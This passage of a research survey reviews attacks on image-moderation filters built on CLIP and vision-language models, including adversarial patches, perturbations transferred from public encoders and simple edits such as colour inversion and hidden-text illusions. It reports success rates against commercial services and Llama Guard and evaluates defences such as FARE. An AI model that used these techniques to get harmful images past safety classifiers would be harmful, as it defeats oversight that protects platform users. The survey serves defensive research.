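| 8 | 70% | 22% |
| 128 | 82% | 27% |
| 255 | 82% | 27% |

The 70% includes conversations that the model missed without any attack. Assuming it still missed those under attack, the faint perturbation got through about 62% of the prompts that the model had originally detected, which is the figure to compare with other attack success rates. The equivalent figure for replies is about 17%.

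Replies were much harder to disguise because the model relied mainly on the chatbot's text, which the image attack did not change. A filter that judges only an uploaded picture has no second source of information.

In the bottom row, the limit of 255 lets the attacker replace the entire picture. A patch is a restricted version of this attack, so in principle it can't do better than the best unrestricted one. The 82% and 27% are only rough ceilings for patches, because the optimisation may not have found the most effective image. They also don't show how close a small patch could come while leaving most of the picture intact.

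### The tests side by side

The table uses individual images for U3-Attack and MMA-Diffusion where the published figures allow it. The Mirage results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and include feedback from the checker.

| Test | Alteration | Attacker's knowledge | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Universal patch | White-box | Stable Diffusion checker, generated images | 95.9% succeeded |
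| Yan and colleagues | Same patch | Transfer, black-box | MultiHeaded and Q16, generated images | 32.8% and 17.6% succeeded |
| Yan and colleagues | Patch and altered words | Black-box | Runway's commercial editor | 33–39% of requests had at least one success |
| Yang and colleagues' method, tested by Yan and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | White-box | Stable Diffusion checker, generated images | 74.6% succeeded |
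| Shi and colleagues | Full-image perturbation of the input | Black-box, with feedback | Three open checkers, generated images | 18.5–100% got past the checker |
| Croce and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | Grey-box | LAION detector, existing images | Accuracy on explicit images fell from 99.6% to 28.2% |
| Croce and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | White-box | LAION detector, existing images | Accuracy on explicit images fell from 99.6% to 0% |
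| Qu and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | White-box | Five small classifiers, real-world images | 0–0.2% accuracy under PGD |
| Qu and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | White-box | LLaVA and InstructBLIP, real-world images | 71.2% and 47.2% accuracy under PGD |
| Chi and colleagues | Full-image perturbation | White-box | Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | Share passed as safe rose from 21% to 70% |

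Only the first two rows measure the effect of a patch without altered words, and both use the same 61 requests. Qu and colleagues' accuracy figures reflect both false positives and false negatives.

### Making harmless images look forbidden

An attacker can also try to make a filter flag harmless content. Chi and colleagues did not test this because making a safe conversation look unsafe "does not seem to be a useful goal". That may be reasonable for a chatbot's safety filter, but on a public platform someone might circulate altered copies of a harmless picture to get people who share it flagged or to create extra work for human reviewers.

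The LAION detector was at least as vulnerable to false alarms. Under Croce and colleagues' grey-box attack, in which the attacker didn't know the classifier, it was correct on only 13.1% of safe images, compared with 28.2% of explicit ones, so false alarms were easier to cause than misses. With white-box access, the attack caused a false alarm on every safe image.

Vision-language models can make the same mistake. A post on the Rosmine ML Blog, *Why this AI thinks the xfinity logo is a hate symbol*, describes a slightly altered company logo that LLaVA called a hate symbol. The perturbation covered the full image and was built with white-box access. The post reports a single example and no success rate, and LLaVA was acting as a general assistant rather than a moderation filter.

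CLIP still recognised what the altered images showed, even though LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. The attack had optimised the images to change LLaVA's written answer, which evidently didn't require changing what CLIP recognised. An image that triggers a false alarm in one vision-language model may therefore not trigger one in a simpler filter, even if both use the same encoder.

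## Tests on commercial moderation services

The two largest recent tests of commercial moderation services, both from 2026, did not use patches. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used public CLIP models to build full-image perturbations, and two small detection services let through every altered image. In July, Alecci and colleagues published an audit of OpenAI, Amazon and Google that used only simple edits such as blur and colour inversion. All three services let through some of the edited images, but the rates varied widely by edit and company.

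### Perturbations built on public CLIP models

Zhang and colleagues started with ten explicit images and ten harmless pictures. They altered each explicit image once for each harmless picture, moving its embedding towards that picture's embedding, which gave 100 altered images. Like Huang and colleagues, they optimised on several public encoders at once:

maximise over x: Σ_f cos(f(x), f(t)), subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

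Here x₀ is the explicit image, t is the harmless picture and f runs over the public encoders. The condition limits the change in each colour value to ε. A change that works on only one encoder adds little to the sum, so the method favours changes that work on all of them.

| Service | Average confidence that the originals were explicit | Altered images flagged | Average confidence that the altered images were neutral |
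|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Check | 99.5% | 0 of 100 | 91.8% |
| Nyckel | 98.4% | 0 of 100 | 90.7% |

The attack success rate was therefore 100% on both services. Each service rated the original images as almost certainly explicit and the altered ones as harmless with high confidence, so a slightly stricter cut-off would probably have caught few of them. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, since faint noise barely affected the small open classifiers in Qu and colleagues' tests.

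Zhang and colleagues don't say which encoders the two services use. One or both might contain a CLIP model, or they might have learned to represent images in a similar way. The result shows that an attack built on CLIP can work on a commercial detector, but it doesn't show that the detector is built on CLIP.

The altered images also got past the safety checks of three commercial image generators in most attempts, although the generators had refused all the originals. In one example, ChatGPT judged such an image suitable for posting on social media, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

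### What the lower bound covers

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a basic method proposed in 2016. They argue that their results are a lower bound on what attackers can do, because "if the simplest known attack already works, the true threat is strictly worse". Their success rates also count every failure, whereas a real attacker could try several versions of an image and use whichever one worked.

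The argument is sound for the services Zhang and colleagues tested. An attacker with a better method can always fall back on the basic one, so knowing more can't make the attacker weaker. But the argument doesn't carry over to other services, where the basic method might fail. In a separate test in the same paper, they perturbed eight photographs of historical events to make vision-language models call the events fake, and success varied by model, from 37.5% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% on a version of Gemini.

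The 100 altered images also came from only ten originals, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If all 100 counted as independent trials, a perfect score would put the true success rate above about 96%, with 95% confidence. If only the originals count as independent, the true rate could be as low as 69%. Zhang and colleagues also chose suitable source and target images by hand, so even the wider range may not apply to typical uploads.

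The researchers also found that images containing prominent text were harder to disguise, probably because the models read the text. In one test, they used screenshots of news articles and tried to make several commercial models name the wrong person as the article's subject. The attack failed on every model when they perturbed only the photograph, but it worked on some models when they perturbed the whole screenshot.

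This is one of the few cases in which researchers confined an optimised change to one region and tested it on commercial models. The change was faint, unlike a patch, and the task was identification, not moderation. Still, it illustrates how a model can use whatever evidence remains in the rest of the image, which would also be a problem for a patch.

### Simple edits on three large services

Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They tested seven edits: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise, greyscale conversion, colour inversion and swapping the red, green and blue channels.

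The comparison of the three services used a random sample of 1,000 pornographic images from a research collection. The table shows attack success rates for the three edits that have no adjustable strength.

| Edit | OpenAI (912 images flagged at first) | Amazon (962) | Google (985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 43.97% | 6.29% |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 1.77% | 1.12% |
| Swapped colour channels | 1.32% | 3.12% | 0.81% |

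For inversion, these rates correspond to 74 images on OpenAI, 423 on Amazon and 62 on Google. The difference between OpenAI and Google could be due to chance, but Amazon's count is clearly higher, even though the researchers counted an image as passed by Amazon only if the service returned no moderation label.

Inversion may get images past Amazon's service because it swaps light and dark areas as well as changing colours. A general dependence on colour doesn't seem to be the cause, since greyscale conversion removes colour completely and got only 17 images past the service.

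Alecci and colleagues conclude that building a moderation service on a large general model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, doesn't make it robust by itself. The inversion results support this conclusion, since OpenAI's service did no better than Google's. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model type, because the designs of the other two services are secret.

### Why only flagged images count

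The study's success rates leave out every image that a service passed before any editing. OpenAI's service, for example, passed 88 of the 1,000 unaltered images. If it also passed the inverted copies of those 88, a total of 162 inverted images would get through, but only 74 of them because of the inversion. Counting all 162 would more than double the apparent effect of inversion.

The distortion would be far worse on UnsafeBench, an image collection from Qu and colleagues. Alecci and colleagues took 3,010 images from its sexual content, violence and self-harm categories, and OpenAI's service passed 2,306 of them unaltered. If those counted as successes, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 76.6%.

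Many of these passes may not be errors, because the collection's labels contain mistakes and its definition of unsafe content differs from OpenAI's policy. The researchers started from the service's decision, so they did not have to determine which label was right.

### How the similarity limit works

The two blurs and two kinds of noise have adjustable strengths, and a strong enough blur would get any picture past a filter by making the picture unrecognizable. The strengths also can't be compared directly, since a blur radius and a proportion of corrupted pixels are different quantities. Alecci and colleagues therefore compared the edits at equal levels of similarity to the original image. They measured this with multi-scale structural similarity, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two images at several levels of detail and gives identical images a score of 1.

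For each image, the researchers kept the strongest tested version of an edit whose similarity was at or above a chosen limit. Suppose five increasing strengths of blur give similarities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.40. With a limit of 0.6, they would keep the third version, and the attack would succeed on that image only if the service passed that version.

At a limit of 0.6, the noise that turns scattered pixels black or white succeeded on 45.53% of flagged images with Amazon's service, 31.68% with Google's and 30.37% with OpenAI's. Lower limits allowed stronger edits and gave higher success rates.

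A rate calculated this way can understate the risk from someone who tries several strengths, because a service might pass a milder version and still flag the strongest one allowed. The similarity score also doesn't directly measure whether a person can recognise the content. The limit doesn't apply to inversion, greyscale or channel swapping, so the percentages for those edits aren't directly comparable with the ones for noise.

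The researchers also dropped the limit and checked whether any tested strength would make OpenAI's service stop flagging an image. Gaussian noise did so for all the images the service had flagged, and the less effective of the two blurs did so for 85.96%. Some of these images must have been badly degraded, so the figures are better evidence of the point at which the filter fails than of useful evasion.

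### Other kinds of content

Alecci and colleagues used only OpenAI's service, which is free, to test content other than pornography. Inversion succeeded on 34.66% of the 704 UnsafeBench images that the service had flagged, about four times the rate for the pornographic sample. On average across all the edits, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service and violent images were generally the hardest.

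The UnsafeBench images may have evaded detection more easily partly because the service gave them lower initial confidence scores. It had flagged less than a quarter of that collection, compared with 91% of the pornographic sample, and an image just above a threshold needs little change to fall below it. The study doesn't compare images with similar starting scores, so it can't separate this effect from a real difference between kinds of content.

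The third collection was Hateful Memes, in which harmful meaning often comes from combining a picture with text. Inversion succeeded on 21.47% of the 1,337 memes that OpenAI's service had flagged. This is not a rate for evading hate-speech detection because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks text for hate but not images. The service passed 88.5% of the unaltered memes and presumably flagged the others for violence, sexual content or self-harm.

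### What the two designs can show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation built on public CLIP models could work on a commercial detector that they couldn't inspect. A few clear successes are enough to show that it can. Alecci and colleagues measured how often simple edits change the decisions of widely used services, which requires a large sample. Their figure for inversion on Amazon has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

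Neither study sent perturbations built on CLIP to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon or Google. A service that fails on inverted photographs may still handle these perturbations well, or the reverse, because the two alter an image differently. Inversion changes nearly every pixel drastically and produces a picture unlike most photographs, while a perturbation built on CLIP changes pixels only slightly and pushes the embedding in a chosen direction.

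Anyone with a photo editor can invert an image, but the result is obviously a negative. Optimising a perturbation takes some knowledge of machine learning but leaves the image looking nearly normal, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that traces can be visible at high resolution.

An older test did send optimised perturbations to some of the large services. Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, altered 50 explicit images using a ResNet-18 classifier as the surrogate, not CLIP. The table shows how many images each commercial service still detected. (Square Attack, despite its name, is a full-image method and doesn't produce a patch.)

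| Service | Unaltered | Square Attack | Square Attack plus blur | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 80% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 90% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Microsoft Azure | 96% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Google SafeSearch | 90% | 76% | 76% | 88% |

Bethany and colleagues describe all the detectors as severely vulnerable. That is fair for Clarifai, but under AutoAttack, Google detected only one fewer image out of 50, and Amazon and Microsoft each detected three fewer. Amazon's detections fell more under Square Attack, but the researchers counted an image as detected by Amazon only if it scored above 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would have counted as an evasion, even though many operators would still block the image.

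Zhang and colleagues' much higher success rate could be due to better surrogates, easier targets or both. Testing the same perturbations on both groups of services would help separate these explanations, but neither study did that.

### Has anyone tested a patch?

No one appears to have published a test of an optimised patch, used on its own, against a commercial moderation service. Yan and colleagues came closest with their test on Runway, but their attack also changed the wording of the request. Brown and colleagues tried their "toaster" sticker on a phone app that only named objects.

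Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, tested an edit that looks more like a patch. They made parts of weapon photographs partly transparent and white, then submitted them to Sightengine and PicPurify, two commercial services that detect weapons. They report that some of the altered photographs evaded both. The attack also succeeded on 52% of images on Microsoft's general object recognition service and 36% on Google's, but neither service was acting as a moderation filter. Borkar and Chen used an ordinary online editing tool and did not optimise any pixels against a model, so this report counts these as simple edits.

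Earlier still, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba by changing scattered pixels inside the person in an image. In one experiment they altered up to 2,000 pixels, about 4% of the picture, within the range of patch sizes in the studies above. The table gives the success rates on pornographic images.

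| Service | Pornographic images that passed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 91% |
| Google | 59% |
| Amazon | 50% |
| Baidu | 13% |
| Alibaba | 12% |

The researchers didn't optimise the colours of these pixels. In a further experiment, they used the services' responses to choose which pixels to change. Baidu had originally flagged only 32 of the 100 violent images, and this attack succeeded on all 32, changing an average of just 38 pixels per image.

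In these tests, changing a small share of an image's pixels was enough to mislead some commercial filters. But dots scattered over the subject can disrupt its outline and texture throughout, while a patch in a corner leaves the subject intact. Li and colleagues found that changing the same number of pixels had much less effect when they spread the changes at random over the image instead of keeping them on the person. The services also can't have been using CLIP, which OpenAI released two years later.

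A patch that works against one commercial moderation service might not work against other filters run by the same company. *MIRAGE: Protecting against Malicious Image Editing via False Moderation* (2026), which is not the Mirage attack described in the previous section, studies perturbations that make image editors refuse a picture. According to the paper, OpenAI's public moderation service differs from the internal filter in the company's image editor. Perturbations optimised against the public service did not reliably trigger the internal filters of commercial editors. These perturbations were meant to cause refusals rather than prevent them, but the researchers faced the same uncertainty about which filter was making the decision.

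### How the companies responded

Little has been published about how companies responded. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, on February 3, 2026, and offered to wait two months before publishing. They had received no reply when the paper came out. Grok appears in other parts of their study. The paper doesn't mention any contact with NSFW Check or Nyckel, the two services that passed all 100 images.

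Alecci and colleagues' paper contains no disclosure statement and no reply from OpenAI, Amazon or Google. Companies can update a hosted model without changing how customers use it, so the success rates measured in the tests may not hold today.

Li and colleagues heard back in 2019 after telling the cloud companies about the weaknesses. They describe the acknowledgements as "very active and positive", but their paper doesn't list any fixes. Greyscale conversion is one of the few edits that both their study and the 2026 audit tested. On pornographic images, its success rate was 11% on Amazon and 4% on Google in the 2019 study, and 1.77% and 1.12% in the audit. The services may have improved, but the two studies used different images, and the 2019 figures come from fewer than 100 images per service.

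## What people who evade moderation have been seen to do

People who evade image filters on real platforms seem to rely mostly on crude alterations such as noise, stickers and blur. The main evidence is several years old. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched two Chinese social networks for pornographic advertisements altered to get past automated detection. They found thousands, but none that they could trace to optimisation against a model.

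### Altered advertisements on two Chinese platforms

Between March and August 2018, Yuan and colleagues collected 3.8 million images from Baidu Tieba, a forum site, and 229,000 from comments on Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both sites ban pornography. Their software first kept the images that contained text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. It then located the people in each picture and ran a custom classifier on each person separately, on the theory that an advertiser can't disguise everything without losing the audience. Finally, it submitted the remaining images to four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

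That left 4,353 images, about one in every 930. On a test set of 500 hand-labelled images, half of them altered advertisements, the software found 85% of those advertisements, and 91% of the images it reported were among them. It wasn't designed to find altered pornography that advertised nothing.

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
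| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid images | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many advertisers combined alterations. All of the alterations count as simple edits. Covering part of the picture, for example with a sticker, most resembles an adversarial patch, but it works by hiding what the detector is meant to find, whereas a patch can sit in a corner and leave the content in full view.

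The altered images got past all four detectors in 35.6% of cases. Yahoo's open model detected the most, at 39.7%, and Clarifai's service the fewest, at 28.5%. These rates understate how well the detectors worked, because Yuan and colleagues had already excluded every altered image that all four caught.

The largest advertising campaign used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture, and posted them from 1,314 accounts. Accounts were often shut down even when their images had got past the filter. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while most of the Weibo accounts were still active.

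The practice may have been unusually common in China. In a smaller check of Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found only six such images among 80,000. They suggest that strict censorship gives Chinese advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Whether any of the images were optimised

Yuan and colleagues looked for optimised images by searching their collection for pictures that looked almost unaltered but still got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their software could have found such pictures, they made 200 by applying faint, gradient-based perturbations to whole images. All 200 fooled Yahoo's model, and the software detected 196 of them. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of edits.

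This is reasonable evidence that faint optimised perturbations were rare on these two sites in 2018, but much weaker evidence about patches. An optimised patch is usually easy to see, so a search for nearly unaltered pictures would have missed it, and the researchers could have classed it as noise or as covering. The advertisers also couldn't have used CLIP, which didn't exist yet.

### The argument that attackers don't compute gradients

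In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of machine learning systems use simpler methods than the ones researchers study. The team included staff of Meta and the security company Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

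Researchers examined the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, excluding pages that were merely unlike the training data, until they had 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The most common tricks, none of which required knowledge of the detector's internals, were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

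However, the sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful optimised attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Zhang and colleagues' perturbations did with two commercial detectors, so a review of uncertain cases would have missed those images.

Apruzzese and colleagues write that they can't rule out that some of the 100 pages came from a gradient-based method, because telling such a method from educated guesswork is extremely difficult. On a 2023 conference poster, they wrote, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

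*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. The paper repeats their claim without a new search for cases, and it does not cover images.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't rule out optimisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, which needs no gradients. The query-based image attacks described earlier work in much the same way.

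### A filter with several layers

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook has four layers of defence against spam, such as a pornographic picture posted to lure people to a link. The first layer checks whether software is doing the posting, the second whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether the account behaves unlike a normal user's. The last layer is content classification, which is the only one a patch could help a spammer evade.

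A blocked user usually can't tell which layer blocked them, which makes it hard to improve a patch by trial and error on the live system. The first layer is also there partly to stop rapid, repeated queries. Building the patch on a public encoder avoids those queries but still leaves the account exposed to the other three layers.

The earlier layers of moderation check for fake accounts and mass posting, so they are a serious obstacle to a spam campaign. But someone who posts one forbidden picture from a genuine account may pass them without trying, which leaves the image classifier as the main automated obstacle.

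### Messages that people can read and models miss

Another way to evade moderation is to hide a message in a picture so that people notice it and models don't. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested this with optical illusions, in which the light and dark areas of an ordinary scene form a slur or a hateful symbol. They cite reports that people have already spread such images online.

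The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,860 pictures, pairing each of 62 hateful messages with each of 30 scene descriptions. They worked the messages into the scenes with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator follow a given shape. Three annotators judged whether they could make out the message. They saw it immediately in 1,031 pictures, and in another 540 only with help, such as blurring or shrinking the picture. These 1,571 pictures made up the test set. Nobody optimised the images against a moderation filter, so they are neither patches nor perturbations.

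Q16, the best of six moderation classifiers, detected 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. None of nine vision-language models detected more than 10.2%. The table compares how some of these systems performed on the hidden messages and on the same messages shown openly.

| System | Slurs, shown openly | Symbols, shown openly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
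| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI's and Google's moderation services missed most of the hidden messages, but they also missed most of the open ones, so the illusion can't explain much of their failure. (As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's service doesn't check images for hate.) The illusion's effect is clearest with GPT-4o, which recognised every open message and almost none of the hidden ones.

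The models seem to miss the messages rather than detect them and classify them as harmless. When Qu and colleagues hid plain digits in the scenes and asked the vision-language models what the images showed, every model identified fewer than 10% of the digits. Blurring the hateful pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%.

CLIP's embeddings suggest why. Illusions showing the same scene lay close together in the embedding space whatever message they contained, and they were more similar to the description of the scene than to the message. The forbidden content hardly affects an illusion's embedding, so there is no need for an adversarial patch to move the embedding away from it.

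### SmuggleBench

In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tricks, many of them from real use. Their SmuggleBench collection has 1,700 images containing harmful text. They gathered 1,100 from the internet, including from communities that try to evade moderation, and generated the other 600. At least two of three annotators had to be able to read each message.

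The researchers used software to group a much larger collection of web images, then had experts review the groups. They identified nine techniques, none of which is an optimised patch. Six make the text hard for a model to read, for example by making it tiny, partly covering it, using messy handwriting or turning it into an illusion. The other three leave it legible but disguise its meaning, for example by surrounding it with a lot of harmless text.

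The test asked vision-language models to copy out any text in the image and then label the image safe or unsafe.

| Model | Images labelled safe | Images whose harmful text the model copied out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, four sizes | 87.7–91.9% | 29.1–31.2% |

Illusions worked best, getting past GPT-5 in 99.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98.8%. Handwriting was much less reliable and got past Gemini in 60.8%. In a smaller test of more models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, every model labelled more than 80% of the images safe. The same companies have since released newer models.

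Li and colleagues didn't start from images that the model had flagged, so the share labelled safe, which they call an attack success rate, isn't one in the sense used here. They also don't report how the models judged the same messages written plainly, so some failures may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. In the three categories with legible text, Gemini copied out the message in 64.2% of images but labelled 83.7% of all the images safe. It may have missed the disguised meaning, or detected it and classified it as acceptable.

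### Whether attackers need optimised patches

The main argument that people evading moderation don't use adversarial patches is that simpler methods take less effort. An advertiser who can add noise or a sticker has little reason to study encoders if enough altered pictures get through, and a campaign with more than 1,200 variants of one picture can still work if most are blocked. For slurs and symbols, a freely available image generator can already produce pictures that evade moderation without attacking any particular filter.

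But these tricks don't suit every kind of content. An illusion can convey a word or a simple shape, but not a photograph whose details matter. Noise, blur and stickers spoil the picture. Some simple edits, such as greyscale conversion, also rarely worked in the recent tests on commercial services. A patch would leave most of the picture intact, so it would appeal more to someone whose crude edits had stopped working.

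Optimisation may also take less effort than the argument suggests, because software can do it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on the task, including time waiting to see what their rivals did. The fourth-placed team also got every page past every detector. It used 9,982 queries, but software sent them, and the work probably took little human effort. For image filters, one skilled person could optimise a universal patch for many unskilled people to paste onto their images.

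Reusing a universal patch makes it easier to catch, because an operator that has identified one copy can search for the others, and the attacker then has to make a new patch. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told researchers in 2022 that the optimisation "is not the expensive part". He considered the expensive part to be building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark. The advertisers on Tieba avoided such a mark with little effort by altering the same picture in many different ways.

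The lack of recorded cases is hard to interpret because a filter doesn't flag the images it passes, so the most successful evasions are the least likely to be recorded. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and colleagues could collect only 32 AI security incidents of any kind, and published accounts often left out crucial details about the company and the system. However, patches should be easier to notice than faint perturbations. If many people were posting pictures with squares of odd-looking pixels, users and human reviewers would probably have seen some of them, though they might have mistaken them for ordinary stickers.

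### Documented cases

None of these studies documents a patch optimised on CLIP, or on any other encoder, in use on a real platform, but their field evidence is a poor test of whether this happens today. Yuan and colleagues' images date from 2018 and the phishing pages from 2022. The images in SmuggleBench are more recent, but Li and colleagues were looking for hidden text and discarded groups of images that didn't fit, probably including any photographs with a patch in the corner. Platforms' enforcement reports and incident records from 2025 and 2026 could contain cases that these studies don't.

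## Defences and how well they have been tested

The best-tested defences for CLIP retrain its image encoder on attacked images, but nearly all of that work used faint changes spread across the whole image. Some defences against patches come with a mathematical guarantee, though researchers developed most patch defences for ordinary image classifiers. A defence that stops existing attacks can still fail against new ones designed around it, so it matters whether the attacker in each test knew about the defence.

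### Retraining the encoder on attacked images

Each step of adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed input. Training CLIP from scratch this way would take a great deal of compute, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained encoder.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels of ImageNet photographs. If image x has label y, its loss is

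L_TeCoA = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

Here z is the attacked image, ψ is the text encoder, t_k is a sentence naming class k, and ε limits the change in each colour value. Training lowers this loss, so the correct label scores highest even on the most damaging version of the image the search can find.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that the loss covers only the ImageNet classes, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. They also note that cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Training may therefore change the lengths, which harms vision-language models such as LLaVA that use the embedding without normalising it.

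Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor text:

L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

φ_orig is a frozen copy of the original encoder. Training pulls the embedding of the attacked image towards the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The clean image is itself one of the permitted values of z, so the same loss also keeps ordinary embeddings near their old positions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this limits how far any image-text similarity can move:

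|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_orig(x), ψ(t))| ≤ (2 / ‖φ_orig(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. Even a change of 0.1 is large for the Stable Diffusion checker, whose thresholds are all near 0.2, so an operator who switched encoders would need to recheck them.

Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. The table gives the bare ViT-L/14 encoder's average accuracy on 13 image datasets. The attacks were white-box and perturbed the full image. The number after each method is the value of ε used in training, on a scale of 0 to 255.

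| Encoder | No attack | Changes up to 2 | Changes up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE reduces ordinary accuracy by 6 or 12 percentage points, about half as much as TeCoA does. The loss varies widely by type of image, so the average is a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular platform would lose. With the milder version of FARE, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5% on a set of everyday objects and from 62.6% to 25.4% on satellite photographs.

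These attacks used the retrained encoders' own gradients, so the attacker did know about the defence. The strength of the attack matters too. Hossain and Imteaj, in *SLADE*, tried to force a vision-language model to output a chosen sentence. With a TeCoA encoder, the attack failed on all 20 attempts after 1,000 steps but succeeded on 3 after 20,000. It never succeeded against FARE or against their own method, SLADE, which aligns separate tiles of the image as well as the whole. (They call the tiles "patches", but SLADE isn't a defence against adversarial patches.)

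SLADE classifies images only slightly better than FARE. With a perturbation limit of 4 in training, SLADE averaged 56.4% and FARE 55.3% across the six reported image sets when there was no attack. Under perturbations of up to 8, they averaged 24.2% and 23.2%. Later gains have also been small. The method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beats FARE by 1.4 percentage points on questions about images at the same attack strength. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on attacked web images and their accompanying texts instead of ImageNet. Its ViT-B/16 encoder scored 56.07% on ordinary images and 33.62% under attack, but the attack could change each colour value by only 1.

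### A robust encoder on unsafe images

Croce and colleagues tested this kind of encoder on a moderation task. They applied FARE to a convolutional version of CLIP and used the resulting encoder, R-CLIP_F, in their nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on a small labelled collection. They also combined this detector with the LAION detector, blocking an image if either one flagged it. The attack perturbed the whole image by up to 8, twice the limit used in training.

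| Detector | Explicit images caught, no attack | Explicit images caught, attacked | Safe images passed, no attack | Safe images passed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CLIP_F | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| R-CLIP_F and LAION | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The LAION detector alone caught 28.2% of attacked explicit images, so either option is a large improvement. This was a grey-box test, because the attacker had the gradients of the robust encoder, R-CLIP_F, but not the labelled collection.

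The 91.0% figure comes from attacking each detector separately and counting an image as caught if either attack failed. Croce and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a real attacker would need a single perturbation that fools both detectors. That reasoning requires each separate attack to be as strong as possible, and the attack on the LAION detector wasn't. A white-box attack on that detector succeeds every time, so it would catch no images attacked this way, and the pair would guarantee only the protection that R-CLIP_F provides.

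Attackers can also cause false alarms more easily with the combination, because they have to fool only one detector to get a harmless picture blocked. Even without an attack, the combination wrongly flags 10.4% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone.

### Whether robust encoders resist patches

All these encoders were trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Their training did not include changes as large as those a patch can make, such as turning a pixel from black to white.

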